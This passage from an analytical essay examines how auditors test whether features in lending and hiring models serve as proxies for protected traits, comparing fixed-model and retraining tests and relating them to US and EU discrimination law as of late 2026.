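This helps explain how the Board could find a gap of 28.3 points and almost no proxying. The Board attributed its result mainly to the weak correlations between race and the individual credit features in the model, none of which exceeded 0.1. But 28.3 points is almost a full standard deviation on a scale of ranks. If one person in ten in the comparison was Black, the correlation between race and the combined score was about 0.3, which makes *R*² at least 0.09. The features together evidently carried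 far more information about race than any one of them did.

Even so, the effect of proxying would be small. The Board found that Black borrowers repaid somewhat less reliably than others with the same score. If including race had lowered their scores by 5 points relative to white people with identical records, then with an *R*² of 0.09, leaving it out would have an effect of about half a point. The finding of little proxying is therefore believable, but one should expect a similar result whenever the features predict race only moderately well, and it doesn't mean that the features contribute little to the gap.

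The weight comparison is also hard to interpret when two features are near-duplicates, because the result depends on which one the auditor calls the proxy. An example that Tschantz uses to discuss what counts as a proxy also illustrates this problem. A gym with separate locker rooms for men and women predicts which exit each customer would like to be picked up at. The preferred exit clearly depends on the locker room, and is related to sex only because sex determines the locker room.

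Suppose the gym uses ridge regression. A model trained on the locker room alone gives it the full weight. When the auditor adds sex, the algorithm splits the weight equally between the two. The weight on the locker room has halved, so the test implies that half of it came from standing in for sex. But if the auditor starts with sex and adds the locker room, the weight on sex halves too, and sex looks like a proxy for the locker room. The data are the same both times, so the reason to prefer the second description has to come from knowledge of how gyms work.

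Lasso regression makes the problem worse, because its weights on near-duplicate features are unstable. When sex is added, the weight on the locker room could fall anywhere between its old value and zero. One training run could therefore suggest that the feature isn't a proxy at all, and the next that it is only a proxy. Training many times would reveal the instability, but not which result is right.

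### When dropping one proxy makes things worse

Features can also track a group jointly. In an experiment in which removing one such feature backfired, Wang, Ustun and Calmon (2019), in *Repairing without Retraining*, simulated people with three features, each equal to −1 or +1. The outcome is nearly always favourable if *X*₁ and *X*₂ are equal, and nearly always unfavourable if they differ. The third feature has a slight effect and is unrelated to group. The first two are distributed like this:

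| *X*₁ | *X*₂ | Share of group 0 | Share of group 1 | Usual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 60% | 5% | favourable |
| −1 | +1 | 0% | 0% | |
| +1 | −1 | 25% | 20% | unfavourable |
| +1 | +1 | 15% | 75% | favourable |

Wang and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 50,000 simulated records and measured discrimination by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two groups' predictions, which is zero if both groups get favourable predictions at the same rate. The divergence was 14.0 percent, and it rose to 24.8 percent when they deleted *X*₁ and retrained. They explain that *X*₁ and *X*₂ are a joint proxy, so removing one of them can't reduce discrimination.

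That explains why the measure didn't fall, and the table suggests why it rose. Each feature on its own is strongly related to group. For example, *X*₂ is +1 for 15 percent of group 0 and 75 percent of group 1. But whether the two features are equal is hardly related to group, since they are equal for 75 percent of group 0 and 80 percent of group 1. The original model bases its predictions on whether they are equal. It can do this with a weighted sum because one of the four combinations never occurs, and it gives *X*₁ a negative weight and *X*₂ a positive one of about the same size. Group 1 has more +1s on both features, so the effects of the two weights largely cancel out. Without *X*₁, the algorithm can't use whether the features match and has to use *X*₂ alone, which differs sharply between the groups.

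The average predictions make this easier to see. These are calculated directly from the set-up, for groups of equal size:

| Model | Group 0 | Group 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three features | 74.7% | 79.7% | 5.0 |
| Retrained without *X*₁ | 65.0% | 89.4% | 24.4 |
| Retrained without *X*₂ | 86.3% | 68.1% | −18.2 |
| Retrained without both | 77.2% | 77.2% | 0 |

By the same calculation, the divergence is about 0.7 percent for the original model and 21 percent after retraining without *X*₁. The second figure is near the published one, but the first is far below the published 14.0 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the description. Both the calculated and published figures show that the divergence increases after retraining.

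An auditor who deleted only *X*₁ would find that the gap narrows by 19 points, and one who deleted only *X*₂ might conclude that removing it reverses the discrimination. An auditor must delete both to see that together they produce the entire gap. Auditors who retrain should therefore also delete features in groups, as the Board did with payment history.

Wang and colleagues didn't run a fixed-model test on this example. Replacing *X*₁ with its average in the original model would widen the gap further, to about 54 points, because *X*₂ would keep its full positive weight with nothing to offset it. Conditional averaging would give a gap of 24 points, the same as retraining. Removing one of two features that offset each other is therefore a bad idea with either method.

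Their own remedy keeps the model fixed and alters the inputs of people in the disadvantaged group, partly at random, until the two groups' predictions match. In this experiment, it reduced their measure to zero. But it requires knowing each person's group at the time of the decision, and they concede that random changes would be awkward in lending, where a rejected applicant could apply again.

### Measuring proxies without an outcome

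All these tests need a model, and most also need repayment records. In November 2026 Sharma proposed a test that needs neither. It measures *proxy capacity*, the extent to which a feature reveals membership in a group, and looks for the most revealing value or range of values.

The auditor divides the feature's values into regions, such as tenths of the sample, and finds the share of group members in each. The feature counts as a proxy if the highest share reaches a threshold

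*Bπ* / (1 − *π* + *Bπ*),

where *π* is the group's share of the whole population and *B* is the strength of evidence that the auditor requires. *B* is the ratio from Bayes' rule, so a *B* of 19 means that the value must be 19 times as common inside the group as outside it. For a group that makes up half the population, the threshold is then 95 percent. For a group that makes up 3 percent, it is 37 percent. A fixed threshold of 95 percent would almost never flag a feature that reveals membership in a small group.

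In one simulation, group members were concentrated in a narrow band of a feature's values and made up about 91 percent of the people in that band. The ordinary correlation between the feature and group membership was only 0.02.

Sharma criticises the Federal Reserve economists' definition for depending on the outcome being predicted. A feature could be a proxy when a lender predicts default within two years but not when it predicts something else, even though the feature reveals just as much about race in both cases. The test also needs outcome records, which a lender reviewing a new feature may not have. These are fair points about convenience, but Sharma's summary of the definition is too strict. Sharma says a proxy must predict the outcome *only* through its association with the group, whereas the economists also counted features that do so in part, such as the age of accounts, which they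 found to be a partial proxy for age.

Another of Tschantz's examples shows why the dependence on an outcome is also useful. A genetic test for the sickle-cell variant is associated with race, so it can act as a proxy for race to some degree. If a doctor uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia, it would be odd to call this proxy discrimination, because the test result has far more to do with the disease than with race. If an employer used the same result to choose whom to hire, the suspicion of proxy discrimination would be much stronger. A measure that ignores the outcome can't distinguish the two cases, because the test's capacity to act as a proxy is the same in both.

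Capacity also can't show whether a model uses the feature. A lender's formula may give zero weight to a feature with high capacity, and the fixed-model test would reveal that in minutes. Nor does capacity predict what happens when the lender removes the feature. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, a value of −1 for *X*₁ is 12 times as common in group 0 as in group 1, while no value of *X*₂ is more than 5 times as common in one group as in the other. With *B* set at 10, a lender would flag *X*₁ and pass *X*₂. Deleting *X*₁ and retraining would then widen the gap from 5 points to 24.

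Sharma acknowledges that the test covers one feature at a time and that several features can pass it separately but still reveal the group together. The auditor also has to lower the threshold when lenders have to estimate race. If the estimates average 0.9 for actual members of a group and 0.1 for everyone else, a region in which 95 percent of people are members will appear to have only 86 percent. This correction fails if the estimates come from the feature under test, so the auditor cannot use the usual method of estimating race partly from addresses when the suspected proxy is the ZIP code.

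Sharma also proposes adjusting a flagged feature instead of deleting it, using the other features to change each person's value until the feature passes. In Californian census data, having no high-school diploma was just strong enough evidence of belonging to the census category "some other race" to count as a proxy at a *B* of 3. A model that predicted income ranked people correctly 89.6 percent of the time with education and 88.7 percent without it. The adjusted feature kept between about half and nine-tenths of that 0.9-point advantage, depending on the strength of the adjustment. This retraining test measured accuracy, so it did not show whether the adjustment changed the gap in predicted income between the groups. Sharma's employer, Upstart, funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

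Sharma suggests that a lender might adjust the length of a person's credit history in this way, because it could be a proxy for age. The Board's results support that suspicion, since features about length of credit history had the strongest correlations with age. But the proxying had given this kind of feature too little weight, which disadvantaged older people, and trimming it would reduce that weight further.

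## Which test fits which claim of discrimination

A rejected applicant and a regulator may both call the same lending model discriminatory but mean different things. The applicant usually means that the model penalized them for some characteristic, while the regulator may mean that the developer should have built a different model. Each claim compares what happened with an alternative, so the test should make the same comparison.

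| Claim | What the comparison changes | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| The lender refused me because of where I live | The information that the model in use received | Fixed-model test |
| The developer's choice of data caused the gap between groups | The information that the algorithm learned from | Retraining test |
| The lender could have used a less discriminatory model | The choice of model | A search over many models, which can start from either test |

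### A refusal because of the feature

The fixed-model test suits the applicant's claim because the model in use is the only one that scored them. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues see this kind of test as a major advantage of models over human decision-makers. An auditor can rerun an application through a model with one fact changed, whereas even honest hiring managers often can't say reliably why they rejected someone.

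Suppose the first made-up lender, whose score is 500 + 2 × income + 40 for a northern address, approves applicants who score at least 650. An applicant who earns 70 and lives in the south scores 640, so the lender refuses the loan. Replacing the district with its average raises the score to 660, and the lender approves the loan.

US credit law comes close to prescribing this calculation. Regulation B requires lenders to give rejected applicants the specific main reasons for the decision. For scoring systems, its official commentary lets a lender compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants and report the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below. This applicant is 10 points above average on income and 20 points below on district, so the lender would have to name the district. In a linear model, mean replacement gives the same 20 points. The commentary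 also accepts a comparison with applicants who scored at or slightly above the cutoff, so lenders have some choice of baseline.

The lender would approve this applicant's loan under either removal rule. Mean replacement already gives a high enough score, and conditional averaging gives a slightly higher one.

### When another feature would have taken over

Lawyers often interpret "because of" with the *but-for test*, under which something caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court described the test as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. It held that firing someone for being gay or transgender is sex discrimination. In *Why the Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, Hellman (2025) notes that the Court's reading of "because of" drew much criticism.

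One difficulty is deciding what to hold fixed. Consider an employer who fires all gay people, including a man attracted to men. If we change the man's sex but keep the attraction to men, the employee is a woman who would have kept her job, so his sex was a but-for cause. If we instead change his sex but keep his homosexuality, the employee is a lesbian, and the employer would have fired her too.

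The two feature-removal tests also differ in what they hold fixed. Removing the feature from a fixed model keeps the model the same, while retraining without the feature keeps only the training procedure the same. The table shows how several versions apply to the applicant from the south, who also banks at a southern branch.

| What the lender would have used | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Its actual model and the applicant's actual district | 640 | refuse |
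| Its actual model, with the district replaced by its average | 660 | approve |
| A model retrained on income alone | 662.5 | approve |
| A model retrained after selecting features again, which adds the bank branch | 648 | refuse |
| A model retrained with bought data that match the district | 640 | refuse |

In the last two rows, the replacement feature is a *backup cause*, which would have produced the refusal if the district hadn't. In the usual example, one assassin shoots a victim while a second waits in case the first misses. The victim would have died anyway, but the first assassin still killed him. Retraining doesn't change the decision about the applicant in these rows, although the address did count against them in the model in use.

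The NESS test, a refinement developed by the legal scholar Richard Wright, deals with such cases. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of actual conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. The applicant's income, address, the formula and the cutoff were together sufficient for the refusal. Without the address, the rest aren't sufficient, because a northerner with the same income scores 680. The lender never bought the extra data, so they aren't among the actual conditions and don't stop the address from being a cause.

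Backup causes can also make the fixed-model test miss a feature's influence. Suppose a model refuses anyone with a flagged ZIP code or a flagged school. An applicant with both is still refused unless the auditor removes both features. Testing features in groups helps, as it does in retraining.

If another feature would have led to the same denials, the developer can argue that deleting the disputed feature would not have got anyone a loan. This is a strong argument about the remedy, but a weak one about whether the model used the feature. If it were a complete defence, the lenders with the most redundant data would be the best protected. For example, if two identical features together produced the whole gap, the developer could excuse each one by pointing to the other.

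US employment law treats these two questions separately. Since 1991, a worker can win under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act by proving that race or sex was a motivating factor in a decision, even if other factors contributed. If the employer then proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, the court can still order it to stop discriminating and to pay legal fees, but can't award damages or reinstatement. The rule covers protected traits but not proxies for them. Other statutes are stricter. In 2020, for example, the Supreme Court required but-for causation under an 1866 law against racial discrimination in contracts.

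The same division would make sense for proxies. The fixed-model test would show whether the model used the feature against the applicant, and retraining would show how much banning the feature would achieve. A developer might also claim not to have known what the feature did in the model. Tschantz cites the legal scholars Westreich and Grimmelmann, who warn that a rule based only on the employer's knowledge would discourage employers from examining their models.

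### The developer's choice of data

Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the *trainer*, a learning algorithm that uses past data to build a scoring model, from the *screener*, which is that model. They argue that the screener results mechanically from the developer's choices and can't add bias of its own. An inquiry into discrimination should therefore examine three choices: the outcome to predict, the features to offer the trainer, and the training procedure, including the choice of training data.

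Their examples show how ordinary these choices can look. A police department that selects officers by predicted arrests will hire different people from one that selects them by predicted rapport with the community. An employer might collect rankings of four-year colleges, which white students attend at higher rates, but not of two-year colleges, which Black students attend at higher rates. A manager who feels threatened by competent women might hire only the women who interviewed badly. If interviews predict performance, a trainer that learns from these hires will underrate women.

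Retraining is clearly better for claims about such choices because it can also test what the developer left out. Suppose an employer records which high school each applicant attended but not their grades. Removing the school from the fixed model shows how the model uses it, but only retraining with grades added can show whether leaving them out hurts good students from poor schools.

Kleinberg and colleagues also divide the group gap mathematically. Let *f*(*x*) be the true productivity of an applicant with full description *x*, and *g*(*x*) the outcome that the developer chose to measure. The trainer sees only a reduced record, *r*(*x*), and produces a model *h*. For any quantity *v*, *D*(*v*) is the advantaged group's average minus the disadvantaged group's. If *g*ᵣ(*x*) is the average of *g* among everyone with the same record as *x*, the model's gap can be written as

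*D*(*h* ∘ *r*) = *D*(*f*) + [*D*(*g*) − *D*(*f*)] + [*D*(*g*ᵣ) − *D*(*g*)] + [*D*(*h* ∘ *r*) − *D*(*g*ᵣ)].

The brackets give the effects of the outcome, the features and the training. Suppose the true gap is 10 points, biased manager ratings raise it to 14, the missing grades raise it to 17 and careless training raises it to 18. The brackets are then 4, 3 and 1. Kleinberg and colleagues call the remaining 10 points structural disadvantage, which exists before anyone builds a model. In practice nobody observes *f* or the full description, so an auditor can estimate parts of this sum but rarely all of it.

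The claim that the screener adds nothing of its own is a little too strong, because the experiments on repeated training found that one procedure can produce models that disagree about many people. An applicant may lose a loan because of that chance variation, and the developer still chose to use that particular model. This is another reason to keep the fixed-model test for individual complaints, and to average over many training runs when the complaint is about the developer.

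A developer can also argue that without the disputed feature it would have bought a substitute. A court could presume that the rest of the pipeline would have stayed the same unless the developer proves otherwise with documents written before the dispute. Only the developer is likely to have such evidence.

All of this requires records. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require firms to store every component of the system, including the training data, and make it available for examination and experiment. Outsiders could then run their own training procedure on the same data. If their model was much more accurate than the firm's, the firm might have trained its own badly in a way that hurt one group. Outsiders could also run the firm's trainer on invented data in which Black applicants are the more productive group. If the resulting screener still strongly favoured white applicants,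 the trainer's behaviour would need explaining.

Systems that retrain constantly, such as those that place online advertisements, may not keep enough data to reconstruct any past version. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that storing that data could be expensive, but note that after the 2008 financial crisis Congress required firms to record every transaction in the $400 trillion swaps market. To run both tests properly, an auditor would also need the exact model that made each decision, the features the developer tried and rejected, the tuning settings and the random seeds.

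### A less discriminatory model was available

Under Title VII, even if an employer shows that a practice with a disparate impact is job-related and necessary for the business, the worker can win by identifying an alternative with a smaller disparate impact that the employer refuses to adopt. Until 2026, the commentary to Regulation B similarly treated a credit practice with a disparate impact as lawful only if it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably achieve as well by less disparate means.

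One retraining test can't refute the claim that a better model exists. Retraining without ZIP codes might leave the gap unchanged even if a different combination of features, or a different model of equal accuracy, would have narrowed it. Retraining is still a natural place to start because it produces a model the lender could use.

The fixed-model test does too. For the lender that gives income and neighbourhood equal weight, mean replacement narrowed the gap much more than retraining did when the groups differed equally on both features, but it also reduced accuracy more. A plaintiff would prefer the model with mean replacement, and the lender would prefer the retrained one. A requirement that the alternative work "as well" might exclude both, since it doesn't specify how much accuracy a lender must give up.

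Kleinberg and colleagues argue that models at least make that trade-off visible. A developer can produce a series of rankings with different disparities and measure how much each one reduces sales or job performance. They ask whether a 1 percent gain in productivity would justify hiring 10 percent fewer minority workers, and then whether a 10 percent gain would justify hiring 1 percent fewer. Most people would probably answer the two cases differently, but the calculation can't determine how large a gain is enough to justify a given reduction.

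Workers also face a practical problem, because Title VII requires them to identify the alternative but the employer has the data. Tschantz quotes Prince and Schwarcz's view that firms using AI will usually have little trouble showing business necessity or rebutting a proposed alternative. A developer who searches for an alternative should check the chosen model on new data, because the fairest of several hundred models may look better than it is partly by chance.

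### Race in training but not in decisions

Searching for fairer models generally requires knowing people's race or sex. For example, Kleinberg and colleagues simulated college admissions using a national survey that followed American students from eighth grade. Their sample was 4,274 white and 469 Black students who had attended a four-year college, and they set admissions so that 14 percent of the admitted students would have a college grade average below 2.75. Black students made up 7 percent of those admitted with a model that ignored race and 19 percent with a model that used it. The shares differed because high school results predicted college grades differently for the two groups.

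But that model uses an applicant's race to make the decision. US law treats this as disparate treatment in most settings, and Kleinberg and colleagues expect courts to be very uncomfortable with it. The legal question is harder for train-then-mask and similar methods, which use race only in training.

For example, suppose the bank that automated its loan officers' ratings approves applicants who score at least 0.75. With race masked, its model gives a score of 0.5*X* + 0.2. A model trained without race would give 0.6*X* + 0.2. An applicant with *X* = 1 scores 0.7 under the masked model, so the bank refuses the loan. If the bank had never used race, the same applicant would have scored 0.8 and got the loan.

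This applicant lost a loan because the bank used race, according to the retraining test. The fixed-model test on race shows no effect, because an applicant of the other group with the same *X* would also have got 0.7. Title VII bans discrimination against a person "because of such individual's race", which seems to favour the fixed-model test. The applicant lost out because of a pattern in other people's records, and so did equally strong applicants of every race.

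The opposing argument is that if the bank chose its training method to raise one group's approval rate, a court might treat the method as a racial preference even though the model is blind. Hellman describes a similar dispute over universities that favour applicants whose parents didn't go to college, partly to admit more Black and Latino students. In a July 2025 memorandum, the US Attorney General called such neutral criteria unlawful if an institution chose them as proxies to advantage or disadvantage people by race.

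A bank that masks race to remove its officers' prejudice has a better argument than one that tries many models and picks the one with the highest approval rate for a chosen group, but masking race is still legally risky. Regulation B bans the use of protected grounds as variables in a scoring system. That ban applies to a model that takes race as an input, but it doesn't clearly settle whether a lender may use race as a variable during development. A separate exception for race-conscious lending has also narrowed. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special credit programmes.

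### What makes a feature a proxy

An applicant may also complain that a neutral feature served as a proxy for race. Whether either test can support that claim depends on how "proxy" is defined.

For Prince and Schwarcz, a feature is a proxy if it is useful *because* of its link to the protected trait. In their example, a life insurer barred from using genetic information instead uses membership of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Suppose 2 percent of customers carry the gene, and each year 10 percent of carriers and 2 percent of non-carriers make a claim. Suppose also that 30 percent of carriers join the group, compared with 1 percent of non-carriers. A model without genetic data would then predict a yearly claim rate of 5.0 percent for members and 2.1 percent for non-members.

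Replacing membership with its average and retraining without it both reduce a member's predicted rate to 2.2 percent. Both tests show that membership matters, but not why. If the insurer instead retrains with genetic data added, the effect of membership falls from 2.9 percentage points to zero, because membership predicts nothing once the gene is known. The Federal Trade Commission used this comparison of weights for insurance scores.

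Hellman interprets Prince and Schwarcz as requiring that a proxy predict the outcome *only* through the protected trait, but Tschantz quotes them as writing "at least in part". The difference determines whether ZIP codes, the most common case, can count as proxies for race. ZIP codes also track wealth and income, so they would still predict repayment if the model included race. They therefore aren't proxies for race on the strict reading, but they can be on the looser one.

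Hellman objects that the strict version misses a plausible case of redlining, and finds that the alternatives miss other cases. A historical account, which she credits to the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson, counts a feature as a proxy if past discrimination explains why it picks out the people it does. This covers ZIP codes but probably not the Facebook group. An intentional account counts a feature, including the Facebook group or the ZIP code, only if somebody chose it in order to reach a protected group. The Supreme Court took this approach in 1979, when it upheld a hiring preference for veterans in Massachusetts although 97.7 percent of veterans were men.

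Hellman thinks all three accounts describe real uses of the word. People want to know whether to treat a decision based on the feature as if it were based on the protected trait. She argues that the answer depends on what discrimination is and why some traits are protected.

To illustrate the first question, she imagines Jack, who rejects racism but unconsciously underrates a Black applicant's qualifications. Jack has discriminated by race if race only needs to have caused the decision, but not if it must have been his own reason for it. A model has no reasons of its own, so on the view that requires one, it will almost never use a proxy unless a person told it to.

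Hellman takes the causal view, and thinks traits such as race and sex are protected because treating people differently on these grounds is more likely to demean them. A feature therefore counts as a proxy if it is causally connected to the trait and using it expresses something similar to using the trait itself. By this standard, marking down graduates of a women's college is a clear case of using a proxy for sex. ZIP codes are a closer case, because of the well-known history of redlining. A preference for first-generation students isn't a proxy for race, even if a university adopts it to increase racial diversity.

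Neither Hellman nor Prince and Schwarcz discuss the choice between fixed-model and retraining tests, so the pairings in this table are inferences from the definitions.

| Account of a proxy | Evidence it calls for |
|---|---|
| Useful because of its link to the trait (Prince and Schwarcz) | Retraining with the protected trait added, to see whether the feature's weight falls |
| Chosen in order to reach the group | Documents on the developer's purpose; retraining can add to suspicion if the feature widens the gap without improving accuracy |
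| Linked to the group by past discrimination | Historical evidence, plus a fixed-model test to show that the model uses the feature |
| Causally connected and similar in what it expresses (Hellman) | A fixed-model test to show that the feature affected the decision, plus a judgement about its social meaning |

Hellman's account explains why people who agree on every number can still disagree about whether a feature is a proxy. But it is harder to apply to one feature among thousands, because it isn't obvious what a weight nobody has seen expresses. Tschantz reports a related argument by Alexander and Cole that hidden proxy use doesn't reinforce negative attitudes, though they expect someone to discover it eventually.

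### US law in late 2026

An executive order in April 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". An order can't repeal a statute, but it can change what agencies enforce. The law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the CFPB had stopped using disparate impact in its fair-lending supervision and enforcement and was instead looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

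The CFPB based its change to Regulation B mainly on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Supreme Court has recognised disparate-impact claims under employment, age discrimination and housing statutes, relying on language about the effects of an action. The agency found no such language in the credit statute. It also worried that fear of liability would lead lenders to consider protected traits when setting policies. Opponents, who wrote most of the roughly 64,500 comments, pointed to the statute's history. A 1976 Senate report said that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a creditor's practices, and named the leading employment case as a guide.

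The new rule took effect on 21 July 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations had sued in May, but Consumer Finance Monitor reports that they didn't ask the court to suspend the rule while the case was pending. Written arguments are due to run until 12 January 2027, and an appeal is likely whoever wins.

For now, a federal credit claim about a neutral feature depends on intent. Neither test can prove intent, though a fixed-model test can show that the feature affected decisions. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the change matters most for credit cards, personal loans and other credit outside the Fair Housing Act.

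Where disparate impact claims are still available, the law requires causation but doesn't fully define the comparison used to test for it. A Title VII plaintiff must show that a particular employment practice "causes" the disparity. If the parts of a decision process can't be separated for analysis, the plaintiff may challenge the whole process as one practice. The statute doesn't specify whether to compare the original model with the same model with one input disabled or with a model trained without that input.

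That silence caused little trouble with the practices courts first had in mind, such as written tests and height requirements. If an employer drops a height requirement, its other rules don't adjust to recover the lost information, but a learning algorithm can recover it from other features when retrained. If a plaintiff challenges only the use of ZIP codes and retraining without them leaves the gap unchanged, the employer can argue that ZIP codes didn't cause it. The plaintiff can avoid that problem by challenging a group of related features or the whole model.

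### Direct and indirect discrimination in the EU

EU law has two similar categories. The Race Equality Directive of 2000, which also covers services available to the public, defines *direct discrimination* as treating someone less favourably, on grounds of racial or ethnic origin, than another person "is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation". The words "would be" allow a comparison with a hypothetical person. The fixed-model test on a protected attribute makes that comparison, but the directive leaves courts to decide which other facts make two situations comparable.

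The EU's Court of Justice has also found direct discrimination without explicit use of the protected trait. In *Dekker* (1990), it held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused for that reason. A fixed-model test showing that a model used a feature so closely tied to a trait would be strong evidence of direct discrimination, whether or not a model retrained without the feature would find a substitute.

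The link was looser in *CHEZ* (2015), about a Bulgarian electricity company that hung meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district and at normal height elsewhere. The Court said this would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept the practice for reasons related to the residents' ethnic origin. It left the national court to determine the company's reasons, which neither test can establish.

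*Indirect discrimination* occurs if an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice would put people of a particular origin at a particular disadvantage. The defendant can justify it by showing that the aim is legitimate and the means are "appropriate and necessary". The directive specifies whom to compare but not what would have replaced the criterion. Retraining is relevant to whether the criterion was necessary, because a model that performs nearly as well when retrained without the feature would suggest that the lender could have managed without it.

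EU data-protection law is more definite about individual decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about an automated credit assessment, the Court of Justice suggested that a company might explain a result by telling the person how much it would have changed if their personal data had been different, which describes a fixed-model test. The ruling is about the right to an explanation, but a rejected applicant could use that explanation as evidence in a discrimination claim.
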